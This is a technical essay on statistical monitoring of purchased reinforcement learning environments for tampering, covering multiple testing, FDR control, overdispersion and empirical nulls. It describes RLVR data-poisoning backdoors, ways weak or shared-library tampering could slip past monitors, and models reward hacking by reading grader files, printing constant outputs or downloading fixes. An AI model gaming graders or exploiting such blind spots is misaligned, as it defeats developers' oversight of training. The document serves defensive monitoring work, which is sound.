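# Multiple testing and supplier-level pooling in the monitoring of reinforcement learning environments

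## Training environments, their suppliers, and why fixed alarm thresholds fail

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers of large language models run this training in thousands of simulated settings, called environments, many of which they buy from outside companies or adapt from public code. If someone has deliberately altered an environment, the model may learn something harmful from it. A developer that wants to find such alterations has to check every environment, and each check carries a small chance of a false alarm. These chances add up over thousands of checks, which statisticians call the multiple testing problem. Hospital regulators, geneticists and economists who audit employers faced this problem long before AI developers did, and most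 of the available methods come from those fields.

### Environments, graders and pass rates

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting with one or more tasks and a grader. Barber and Denain, who gathered input from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe examples such as a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model has to build a pivot table from raw data, and a code repository frozen at a point in its history when it contained a bug. The task contains the instruction, and the grader scores how well the model carried it out. The grader can be a set of software tests, a comparison with a reference answer, or a second language model with a marking scheme. A rollout is one attempt by the model at a task, ending in a reward. An environment's pass rate is the share of its rollouts that the grader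 accepts.

Learning depends directly on the pass rate. A widely used family of algorithms runs a group of rollouts on the same task and subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. A positive difference makes the model's choices in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25, so the difference is +0.75 for each passing rollout and −0.25 for each failing one (some versions then rescale these numbers). If all 16 pass, or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model on groups of 16 and dropped the groups in which every rollout earned the same reward.

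This is why buyers care so much about difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The second criterion is noisy, because a task with a true pass rate of 2% would produce no successes in 64 rollouts about 27% of the time (0.98⁶⁴). Developers already collect pass rates to apply these criteria, so a monitor can use them with little extra work.

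Pass rates also limit what an attacker can do, at least under algorithms that compare rollouts within a group. If an environment rewards only a behaviour the model never produces, its pass rate is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Effective tampering therefore has to reward something the model already does occasionally.

How many environments a developer has depends on what it counts. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training a coding agent in approximately 120,000 environments. It lists 90,000 coding tasks with real prompts and 30,000 with synthetic ones, so an environment there seems to be a single task. Zarov and colleagues count 147 environments containing 2.2 million tasks, and their training run used 30,509 of those tasks. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automatically built 807,693 software environments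 from more than 52,000 public code repositories. A monitor can run one test per task or one per group of tasks, and the choice can change the number of tests a hundredfold or more.

### Who supplies them

For monitoring purposes, a supplier is the company, team or repository that a set of environments comes from. Some suppliers are start-ups that build almost nothing but environments. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that their main advantage is being able to staff a project faster than a developer could hire. Developers also build environments in-house, partly to avoid paying an outside supplier's margin and partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Software companies are natural partners for environments based on their own products. Public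 repositories also count as suppliers, and those behind *SWE-Universe* contributed about 15 environments each on average.

Contracts for environments often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and one researcher mentioned a range of $300,000 to $500,000. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. At those prices, a contract in that range buys 150 to 2,500 tasks, so a supplier with 100 single-task environments in a developer's collection would be a small one. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Quality control is hard to scale with this growth, and one founder called it the main bottleneck in the business.

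Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so buyers have a strong reason to accept products their competitors also use. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that American data companies sell Chinese developers roughly half a billion dollars of data, and mentions reports that some of those developers bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI. A fault in a shared product, accidental or deliberate, would reach several developers at once.

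### Tampering and the Mercor breach

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden trigger in language models by poisoning less than 2% of the training data, without changing the program that verifies the rewards. The models did as well as before on benign tasks, but the trigger degraded their safety performance by 73% on average. In reinforcement learning for robots and other control problems, an attacker who supplies only the simulator can implant a backdoor by changing how the simulated world responds, without altering or observing the rewards.

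Both results mean that a monitor can catch tampering only if the tampering changes something the monitor measures. A monitor that tracks only pass rates will miss a backdoor that leaves them unchanged, whatever statistical method it uses. Accidental defects can also change the same measurements without any tampering. An audit cited in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks were open to cheating.

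No case of a supplier delivering deliberately altered environments appears to be public. The nearest event is a data theft from Mercor, an AI startup. In March 2026 a hacking group known as TeamPCP published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the group used a maintainer's credentials, obtained through an earlier attack on a security scanner, and that the malicious versions stayed online for roughly 40 minutes. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers, and reports that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data,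 including source code.

This was a data breach. The press coverage describes copying and extortion but doesn't mention anyone altering an environment. Kannegieter wrote in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* shortly after the breach that the specific contents of the leak were unknown.

The case matters for monitoring because it shows how far a single compromise can reach. The Next Web reports that the malicious code harvested access keys, cloud credentials and the secrets of automated build systems. Such credentials often let their holder change files as well as copy them, so an intruder with a different aim could have altered any environment they protected, for every customer of the supplier. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated and carried on. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor had lost Meta's business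 because of the breach, but was in talks to double its valuation and had bought another AI-training start-up. Mergers of this kind put more environments under the same access controls, which is another reason to expect tampering, if it happens, to cluster within a supplier instead of spreading evenly across the whole collection.

### What a fixed threshold does with 5,000 environments

Suppose a developer scores every environment, with higher scores more suspicious. Even clean environments get different scores, because each score is based on a limited number of rollouts and because environments differ in many harmless ways. The null distribution is the distribution of scores among clean environments. A p-value is the probability, under the null distribution, of a score at least as extreme as the one observed. A z-score is a score rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the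 null distribution. If the null distribution is normal and only high scores count as suspicious, a z-score of 2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.023 and a z-score of 3 to about 0.0013. The simplest monitor uses a z-score threshold fixed in advance and flags any environment that exceeds it for closer inspection.

As an illustration, suppose 50 suppliers each provide 100 environments, for a total of 5,000. One supplier has tampered with 20 of its environments, raising each one's score by 2 standard deviations. The other 4,980 are clean. The tampered environments make up 0.4% of the total, and whether so small a share could implant a working backdoor is an open question. Guo and colleagues report a poisoning rate under 2%, which would correspond to fewer than 100 of the 5,000 environments.

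With a threshold of z > 2, 2.275% of the clean environments, about 113, are flagged by chance. The tampered scores now centre on 2, so half of them, 10, are flagged too. The developer has 123 flags to inspect, and 113 are false alarms. If it discarded every flagged environment without inspection, and each held one task at the prices above, it would throw away between $23,000 and $226,000 worth of clean environments and still keep half the tampered ones.

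Raising the threshold to z > 3 cuts the false flags to about 7. But a tampered environment is now flagged only if chance puts its score at least one standard deviation above its expected value, which happens 16% of the time. Only about 3 of the 20 tampered environments get flagged, and the other 17 or so stay in the training set.

Statisticians use two standard measures of false flags. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false flag in the collection. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of flags that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected value of V / max(R, 1), where R is the number of discoveries and V is the number of false ones. The 1 in the denominator makes the share zero when there are no discoveries.

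To hold the family-wise error rate at 5%, the developer can divide 5% by the number of tests. That gives a p-value cut-off of 0.00001 for each environment, or a z-score of about 4.26. The table compares the three thresholds, assuming the scores are normal and independent.

| Threshold | Clean environments flagged (average) | Tampered environments flagged (average, of 20) | Chance of at least one false flag | FDR |
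|---|---|---|---|---|
| z > 2 | 113 | 10 | practically 100% | 92% |
| z > 3 | 7 | 3 | 99.9% | 68% |
| z > 4.26 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 5% | 4% |

The strictest threshold is nearly useless, even though both of its error rates are low. About 79% of the time it flags none of the 20 tampered environments. Its FDR is low largely because it flags nothing in three rounds out of four, and an empty list contains no false flags. A low FDR alone therefore doesn't prove that a monitor works, and evaluating one also requires measuring how much of the tampering it finds.

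How well the strict threshold works depends on how much tampering raises scores. If the shift were 6 standard deviations instead of 2, the threshold would catch about 19 of the 20. Weak tampering is harder to catch, and a careful attacker would presumably choose it.

A fixed threshold also produces more false flags as the collection grows. At z > 3, a developer with 147 clean environments should expect a false flag in about one of every five rounds of checks. With 120,000 environments, the expected number is 162 per round, and with the 807,693 in *SWE-Universe* it is nearly 1,100. Testing the 30,509 tasks that Zarov and colleagues used, instead of their 147 environments, would raise the expected number from 0.2 to 41, even though the underlying material is the same.

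For a first round of inspection, the FDR seems a more sensible target than the family-wise rate. A flag at that stage takes some staff time, and a developer can tolerate a known fraction of wasted inspections. The family-wise rate suits decisions where even one mistake would be serious, such as publicly accusing a supplier. Controlling the FDR requires a threshold that adapts to the scores, as in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Applying fixed thresholds to single environments also wastes information, because all the tampered environments in the example come from one supplier. Pooling scores by supplier uses that information.

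### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published an account of using FDR control or pooling evidence by supplier to monitor its training environments. The market is secretive, so this is weak evidence about what happens in practice. Developers have described other kinds of audits.

Zarov and colleagues give the most detailed account. Every one to three days, they extracted records of between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from the training logs. They looked for contradictions such as two final results in one session, sessions lost to crashes, suspicious actions such as reading the grader's files, and large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. They also reconstructed the model's submissions from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what those submissions did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it, and over the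 whole run they merged 305 fixes into 114 code repositories. Checking by hand works well against false alarms when the signs are specific, since legitimate work rarely involves opening the grader's files. It would help much less with a modest shift in a score, because no single line in the log can show whether the shift reflects a real problem.

Two other developer reports describe broadly similar defences. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes regular offline audits and a grader that gives confirmed cheating a reward of zero. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) combines fixed rules with a language model's judgement, excludes confirmed cases from training and can flag suspicious ones for further review. Both teams were looking for cheating by the model. An environment that someone has rigged to reward the wrong behaviour is a different problem,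 because a model may earn its reward there without breaking any rule.

The closest use of false discovery rate (FDR) control by a developer comes from Google DeepMind, but it applies to finished models rather than training environments. Madras and colleagues search for patterns in a model's behavior, such as whether its summaries of famous novels run past 100 words more than a fifth of the time. Each candidate pattern is a hypothesis, and an automated search can propose a great many. Existing search methods that rely on language models had FDRs between 40% and 95%. Adding a formal FDR procedure brought the rate down to around the 10% target, but reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36% for the same number of queries.

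## Giving each environment a comparable score

A procedure that controls the false discovery rate needs a p-value for every environment, but a training log contains only rewards. To turn rewards into p-values, a developer has to choose a statistic that tampering would change, predict its value for a clean environment, estimate how far clean environments usually stray from that prediction, and express the observed difference on a common scale. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the usual spread, because "clean" only means that nobody altered the environment on purpose. A clean environment can still have many accidental faults, which also affect its score.

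### From pass counts to z-scores

The simplest statistic is the number of passes. Suppose a model makes n = 64 attempts in an environment, and similar tasks have a pass rate of p = 25%. The expected number of passes is np = 16. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to pass, the count y follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), which is about 3.5 here. The z-score is then

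z = (y − np) / √(np(1 − p)).

An environment with 23 passes in 64 rollouts gets a z-score of 2.0. The running example assumes a shift of 2 standard deviations for its 20 tampered environments, which means about 7 extra passes in 64, or a pass rate of 36% instead of 25%. With 1,024 rollouts, a rise of less than 3 percentage points gives the same z-score.

England's hospital regulator used scores of this kind to decide which hospital trusts to inspect. Its data ranged from mortality ratios to survey responses, and *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) recommends z-scores because they put such different indicators on one scale. A developer can also choose among different indicators. In one environment that Zarov and colleagues used, the model had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format. An interpreter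 that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. The share of sessions with identical scores would reveal this problem more clearly than the average reward.

The expected value is harder to get right. A developer might take it from human difficulty ratings, an older model's results on the same task, or the average of similar tasks. Human ratings can mislead, as results on *SWE-bench Verified*, a public set of real software bugs, show. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan compared the pass rates of 134 public submissions to this benchmark on "hackable" tasks, whose tests accept a wrong solution, with their pass rates on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on the hackable tasks, but most of this gap reflected whether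 the model that Rajan used to attack the tests could pass the task at all. Random sets of tasks, matched on that as well, reached the same gap 9% of the time. When Rajan pooled three rounds of attacks, the figure fell to 1.4%, so a modest real effect probably remains. A pass rate above what difficulty predicts may therefore mostly reflect error in the prediction.

An older model's pass rate should predict better, provided that the environment was already clean when that model ran in it, but it is also noisy. If the baseline and the new count each come from 64 rollouts, the difference between them has about 1.4 times the standard deviation of a single count. The regulator's infection targets show the danger of treating a baseline as exact. Each trust had to cut its cases of MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection, from the level of a single year. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a trust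 in Somerset that had 37 cases one year and 23 the next, which became its baseline. It then had 40, 41 and 38, and missed three of its four targets. The low baseline was probably luck. An environment whose first count is low by chance will seem to jump in the same way.

### Errors with small counts

The formula for z assumes that a binomial count is approximately normal, which fails for hard tasks, such as those near the 2–3% minimum pass rate that some buyers set. At a true pass rate of 2%, 64 rollouts produce 1.28 passes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.12. Four passes give z = 2.43, and the normal approximation puts the probability of a result at least that high at 0.008. The exact binomial probability is 0.039, about five times as large.

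The error grows further into the tail. Five passes give z = 3.3 and an approximate p-value of 0.00045, but the exact value is 0.0092, about twenty times higher. If all 4,980 clean environments in the running example were this hard, a threshold of z > 3 would flag about 46 of them instead of 7. This happens because the pass count can't fall below zero, so its distribution has a longer tail on the right, where suspicious scores fall.

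This particular problem has an easy fix, since any statistical package will compute the exact probability. Turning the exact value of 0.039 back into a z-score gives 1.76, which can go on the same scale as everything else. Exact p-values are slightly conservative, because a count can only move in whole steps. Spiegelhalter and colleagues use a compromise called the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result itself. For high counts it is

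P(Y > y) + P(Y = y)/2,

or 0.024 for four passes. Mid-p-values are better centred, so they suit averaging and ranking, but they lose the guarantee. A monitor that flagged every mid-p-value below 0.025 would flag all environments with four or more passes, and 3.9% of clean ones would be among them.

With so few expected passes, even zero is a common result, so a low count can never be suspicious. A developer worried about tampering that makes a hard task fail would need many more rollouts, or another statistic, to detect it.

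### Faults that nobody planted

Exact probabilities account only for luck in the rollouts. They assume the developer knows the clean environment's true pass rate, but accidental faults change that rate.

Zarov and colleagues found such faults in many of their 147 environments when they audited them, and merged 305 fixes into 114 repositories. Sixty environments gave the model some form of the reference answer, mostly through feedback text or error messages. The team also fixed failures that killed sessions in 49 environments, and misgrading or broken tasks in 34. In 16, a constant answer earned much of the score. These categories overlap. The team had checked its environments before training, but found many kinds of fault only when the model exploited them.

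Faults in an environment can have a very large effect on rewards. In one audit of OpenSWE, a public set of coding tasks, the model had downloaded the repository or the fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. Faults can also lower scores, for example when a grader crashes and returns a zero that the training procedure treats as a genuine failure.

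These counts cover only environments with at least one merged fix, so they miss any fault that the model never ran into or the team never noticed. One team audited its own collection with one model, looking for bugs and cheating. Nothing in its account suggests that someone planted the faults, but the audit wasn't designed to check for that.

Rajan's audit is much smaller and checks each case more strictly. Rajan gave an attacker model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix for each of 49 *SWE-bench Verified* tasks. For each task, the model proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches in the task's own software container and counted a patch as an exploit only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the correct fix on a handful of inputs. By this measure, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable with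 Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% were hackable over three runs.

The higher figure probably overstates the risk in training, because a model in training doesn't see part of the answer. When Rajan withheld that part, the rate for Sonnet 5.5 fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently can also be a legitimate alternative. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, the two rates drop to 8.2% and 21.8%. The 49 tasks come from just two code repositories, and a language model wrote the inputs for the comparison.

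Even the low estimates are far above the 0.4% of environments that were tampered with in the running example. A clean collection will therefore contain many environments with higher pass rates than their difficulty predicts, and some tampering would also raise pass rates this way. Moving from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.5 can raise an environment's pass rate too, even if nobody has changed the environment, because the newer model may be good enough to exploit a weak test that did no harm before.

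### What the extra spread does to false alarms

Unmodelled difficulty and accidental faults both spread out the scores of clean environments more than chance alone would, which statisticians call overdispersion. Suppose the z-scores of clean environments have a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. The table gives the average number of false flags among the 4,980 clean environments.

| Threshold | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.3 |
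|---|---|---|
| z > 2 | 113 | 309 |
| z > 3 | 7 | 52 |
| z > 4.26 | 0.05 | 2.6 |

The strictest threshold has the largest relative increase, with about 50 times as many false flags. It should produce a false flag in one round out of twenty, but it now produces two or three in every round.

A standard deviation of 1.3 is not an extreme assumption. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) fits a null distribution with a standard deviation of 1.33 to a set of gene expression data. It also shows that a histogram of all the p-values is a simple check on the assumed standard deviation. P-values from clean cases should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the histogram should be nearly flat apart from a bump near zero. For the gene data, it was clearly uneven with a standard deviation of 1 and much flatter with 1.33.

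Dividing every score by 1.3 brings the false flags at z > 3 back to 7, but it also makes tampered environments harder to find. Their shift of 2 is now only 1.5 standard deviations, and if their scores are as spread out as the others, the threshold catches between one and two of the 20 instead of three. The only way to recover the lost detections is to explain some of the extra spread. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* recommends adding the missing explanatory variables first and treats a purely statistical correction as a last resort. For environments, that would mean building a better difficulty model and repairing the worst faults, though some unexplained spread will remain.

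### Adjusting for spread as hospital regulators do

Hospitals differ in ways that their regulator doesn't measure, and comparisons that ignore this produce too many outliers. In Spiegelhalter and colleagues' data on changes in MRSA rates, 16 of 168 trusts fell outside the limits, when about 8 would be expected to by chance. Spiegelhalter (2005) tried the two common corrections on English hospital data in *Handling over-dispersion of performance indicators*.

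The multiplicative correction estimates an overdispersion factor φ, the average of the squared z-scores, and divides each z-score by √φ. It assumes that the extra spread inflates every environment's standard deviation by the same proportion. Since real outliers would inflate φ, analysts usually pull in the extreme scores first, which is called Winsorising. *Monitoring Digital Health Equity Across the Digital Front Door*, which compares access to online health services between groups of Americans, Winsorises at 10% and checks the results at 5% and 20%. If Winsorising replaces the top and bottom tenth of scores with the values at the cut-offs, it also pulls in ordinary scores. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, this reduces φ from 1 to about 0.68. A developer who didn't correct for this would estimate a true spread of 1.3 as only 1.07 and leave most of the excess spread uncorrected.

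The additive correction treats the extra spread as real variation between clean environments. If r is the observed pass rate, p the predicted one and s² = p(1 − p)/n the variance from rollout luck, the score becomes

z = (r − p) / √(s² + τ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of clean environments' true pass rates around their predictions. One way to estimate τ² is to take the variance of r − p across all environments and subtract the average s². The method assumes that the true rates scatter normally and that τ is the same for every environment, or at least within groups of similar ones.

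The choice between the two corrections matters most when environments have different numbers of rollouts. For example, two environments might both have a predicted pass rate of 25% and an observed rate of 35%, but one has 64 rollouts and the other has 1,024. Their unadjusted z-scores are 1.8 and 7.4. If τ, the usual difference between clean environments, is 4 percentage points, the additive scores are 1.5 and 2.4. The additive correction shrinks the second score much more than the first, whereas a multiplicative one would shrink both by the same proportion. With the additive correction, an environment with these pass rates can't score above 10/4 = 2.5, however many rollouts it has. Spiegelhalter found that both corrections gave reasonable results but judged the additive one to have the stronger conceptual basis, and the regulator adopted it.

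Such corrections can greatly reduce the number of outliers. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares 41 hospitals and estimates an overdispersion factor of 4.39. Several hospitals were outliers before the correction, but only two were afterwards, one of them for doing better than expected.

### Estimating the null distribution from the scores themselves

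A developer with thousands of scores can measure their spread directly, without explaining why they are too spread out. Efron (2004) proposed this for genomics in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*. Almost all scores near the centre of the histogram should come from uninteresting cases, so the developer can estimate the null distribution from the central peak. This estimate is called an empirical null.

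Efron fits a smooth curve f(z) to the histogram. The location of its highest point, δ₀, estimates the centre of the null distribution. The width comes from how sharply the curve bends there:

σ₀ = [−(d²/dz²) log f(z)]^(−1/2), evaluated at z = δ₀.

This works because the logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola whose second derivative is −1/σ² everywhere. The corrected score is (z − δ₀)/σ₀. True outliers distort ordinary measures of spread, though these are easier to compute. In Efron's data on drug-related mutations in HIV, half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles gave a spread of 1.47, while the central peak gave 1.20.

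Using a standard deviation of 1.20 instead of the theoretical value of 1 changed the conclusions. For a mutation score of −3, the estimated chance of a false discovery was about 10% under the theoretical null and 61% under the empirical one. The effect was larger in a breast cancer study of 3,226 genes, where the theoretical null produced 35 interesting genes and the empirical null, with a standard deviation of 1.58, produced none. Efron suspected unmeasured differences between patients, and he also found correlations between samples that the test had assumed to be independent. The data could not distinguish the 35 genes from the background, but this doesn't prove that they were false discoveries.

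The empirical null can also be narrower than the theoretical null, which has a standard deviation of 1. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) reports a standard deviation of 0.75 for another set of HIV data. The z-scores of environments could be too narrow in the same way if the difficulty model were fitted to the same rollouts it is used to score, because it would then fit some of the random variation. With a standard deviation of 0.75, a threshold of z > 3 would be equivalent to 4 standard deviations, and the monitor would miss tampering that a corrected threshold could catch.

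Efron's method assumes that the null is roughly normal near its centre and that at least 90% of the cases belong to it. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* stresses that small errors in the estimated null can also affect the result. If the true standard deviation is 1.3 and the estimate is 1.2, a corrected threshold of 3 lets through 14 false flags instead of 7. The choice of fitting method also matters. In protein data analysed in *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023), the same false discovery procedure made 102 discoveries under one fitted normal null and 240 under another.

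### Comparing with trusted environments

A set of environments that the developer trusts removes the need for a normal curve. The developer scores the trusted environments, scores the new one in the same way, and counts. If n is the number of trusted environments, then

p = (1 + number of trusted environments with a score at least as high) / (n + 1).

This is called a conformal p-value. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies its use for finding outliers in large batches. Any score works, including one from an opaque machine-learning model, as long as nobody used the n trusted environments to build it. The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that a clean new environment is as likely as any of the trusted ones to take any given place in the ranking.

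With n trusted environments, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so 99 trusted environments can never give a p-value below 0.01. Matching the threshold of z > 3 takes at least 740, and reaching the family-wise cut-off of 0.00001 takes at least 99,999. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) describe ways to use scarce reference data for both training and comparison, but with weaker guarantees. Their software can also smooth the reference scores to get smaller p-values, but smoothing removes the guarantee entirely.

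Even with enough reference data, the p-values are only correct on average over all possible reference sets. With 999 trusted environments and a cut-off of 0.005, the 4,980 clean environments should produce 25 false flags on average. The expected number for a particular reference set could easily be 14 or 36, and it would stay the same for every later check against that set. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that hold for a given reference set with a probability chosen in advance, though using them sometimes means missing more outliers. They also show that a shared reference set makes the p-values depend on each other. The standard procedure for false discovery control remains valid under this dependence, but some methods of combining p-values do not. With three times as many new cases as trusted ones, a common combined test with a nominal 5% error rate has an actual error rate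 of 20.5%.

Exchangeability may be the hardest condition to meet. A developer is likely to trust its own environments most, but these may differ from purchased ones in subject, difficulty and style. They may also have fewer accidental faults. If engineers have spent months removing leaks from the reference set, ordinary leaks in a supplier's product will look anomalous, and the p-value will reflect workmanship rather than tampering. A better reference set would be a random sample of purchased environments, inspected closely for tampering but with accidental faults left in for scoring. The inspection would be expensive and could still miss some tampering.

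### Movement common to all environments

All the environments train the same model, so when it improves, pass rates rise nearly everywhere, and clean environments look suspicious against a baseline from last week. Zarov and colleagues' model went from 46.3% to 51.8% on average across 16 benchmarks that it hadn't trained on. In the example with 64 rollouts and a predicted pass rate of 25%, suppose the model's progress has raised the true rate to 35% in every clean environment. About 14% of them, or some 700, would then have z > 3.

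A fault in shared software can also lower many pass rates on the same day. Besides repairing individual environments, Zarov and colleagues had to fix the toolkit used to build the environments and the platform that ran them.

The developer can measure each environment against the others by computing its change since the last check, subtracting the median change across the collection, and standardising the result. The median is safer than the mean because a few tampered environments barely affect it. Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are a better scale than percentages because pass rates on easy or nearly impossible tasks have little room to move. The same increase in log-odds that raises a pass rate from 25% to 35% raises one of 2% to only 3.2% and one of 90% to 93.6%, so subtracting 10 points from each change would remove far too much from the last two.

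The model doesn't improve at the same pace in every environment, so subtracting a single median still leaves differences that have nothing to do with tampering. Zarov and colleagues' training procedure also chose environments more often while the model was making progress in them, so the model got far more practice in some than in others. A more precise method would subtract the median of environments with a similar subject and amount of training. But if a group is so small that most of its environments come from one supplier, subtracting its median would also remove the effect of that supplier's tampering.

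### When tampering is widespread

Every method that estimates what is normal from the collection itself can fail if tampering is so common that tampered environments no longer stand out. The overdispersion corrections would treat the tampering as ordinary variation, and an empirical null would widen or shift to fit it.

Efron calculated how much non-null cases can distort the estimates when each score has a true standard deviation of 1 around its own expected value. If 10% of the cases are not null, they can raise the estimated standard deviation to at most 1.04 and move the centre by at most 0.07, however they are arranged. At 30%, the limits are 1.22 and 0.27. The 20 tampered environments in the running example would have almost no effect, and one supplier that tampered with all 100 of its environments would have little.

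The correction could hide a compromised component that all suppliers use. If an altered grading library raised every score by 2, the peak of the histogram would move to 2, the correction would subtract it, and every environment would look normal. Subtracting the median change would also hide the shift. Intensive care monitoring has a milder version of this problem. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch units, warns that systematic differences in mortality may remain among units that fall within limits widened for overdispersion.

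Trusted environments help here only if they don't use the compromised component. A developer can also keep a record of δ₀, σ₀ and the median change, and investigate when one of them moves without an obvious reason. These values usually move because of progress in training, so the cleanest check is to rerun an old, frozen copy of the model. That copy can't have learned anything, so if its pass rates rise everywhere, something in the environments or the software around them has changed. This check requires extra rollouts, and it can't detect tampering that was already there when the copy first ran.

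## Controlling the share of false alarms in one round of checks

Once every environment has a p-value, the developer has to decide how small it must be to justify a flag. The Bonferroni correction, which produced the earlier threshold of z > 4.26, flags every environment with a p-value of at most α/m, where α is the tolerated family-wise error rate and m is the number of tests. Each clean environment is then flagged with probability at most α/m. The probability that at least one clean environment is flagged is at most the sum of these probabilities, which can't exceed α, however strongly the scores are correlated. In the running example, though, this threshold caught almost none of the tampering.

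Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead. They argued that a false flag does less harm among many correct flags than among few. One of their examples is screening chemicals for possible drugs, where researchers want as many candidates as possible but too many false leads would burden the next phase of testing. A developer that inspects flagged environments faces much the same trade-off.

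### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The developer chooses a level q, the highest acceptable false discovery rate, and then takes three steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with its own cut-off, iq/m.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its cut-off, and flag that environment and all those with smaller p-values.

The table works through ten p-values at q = 0.10. The last column estimates the share of flags that would be false if the list of flags ended at that row. If all ten environments were clean, a cut-off of p would produce 10p false flags on average, so the estimate is 10p divided by the number of flags.

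| Rank | p-value | Cut-off | At or below cut-off? | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | yes | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | yes | 2% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.03 | no | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 | no | 14% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.06 | no | 20% |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.07 | no | 31% |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.08 | no | 51% |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.09 | no | 72% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.10 | no | 88% |

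The procedure flags the first four environments. The third misses its own cut-off but is still flagged because the fourth meets the cut-off for rank 4. This is reasonable because extending the list from 0.032 to 0.038 adds another flag for very little extra risk, which lowers the estimated false share (last column) from just above 10% to 9.5%. Bonferroni at the same level uses a single cut-off of 0.01 and flags two environments.

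Benjamini and Hochberg applied both methods to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial report included 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events, and its claim of lower mortality was based on a p-value of 0.0095. At a level of 0.05, three of the 15 differences are significant under Bonferroni, not including mortality, and four are significant under the new procedure, including mortality.

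Whether an environment is flagged therefore depends on the other environments' scores as well as its own. Suppose that 100 of the 4,980 clean environments in the running example had accidental faults that gave them p-values close to zero. At q = 0.10, these faults would raise the p-value cut-off from 0.00002, the value for a lone flag, to about 0.0023 (z > 2.83). The procedure would then flag about 115 environments on average: the 100 faulty ones, 11 with nothing wrong, and 4 of the 20 tampered ones. The false discovery rate would be about 10% if accidental faults count as genuine discoveries, but about 96% of the flags would be false for a developer who cares only about tampering.

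### Why the guarantee holds

If the p-values are valid and independent, the false discovery rate is at most q·m₀/m, where m₀ is the number of clean environments. Benjamini and Hochberg proved this by induction on the number of tests, but there is a shorter argument.

Suppose we replace one clean environment's p-value with 0, and let K be the number of flags the procedure would then raise. K depends only on the other environments. With its real p-value, the environment is flagged exactly when that p-value is at most Kq/m. The total number of flags is then also K, so the environment contributes 1/K to the false share. Because its p-value is independent of the others, the probability of this flag given K is at most Kq/m. Its expected contribution is therefore at most q/m, whatever K is. Summing over the m₀ clean environments bounds the expected false share by q·m₀/m.

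This argument depends on accurate p-values. If the clean z-scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 and the developer assumes it is 1, the procedure at q = 0.10 flags about 44 environments in the running example. About 40 of them are clean, so the true share of false alarms is around 90%. Using an empirical null, which estimates the spread from the scores themselves, matters at least as much here as the choice of procedure.

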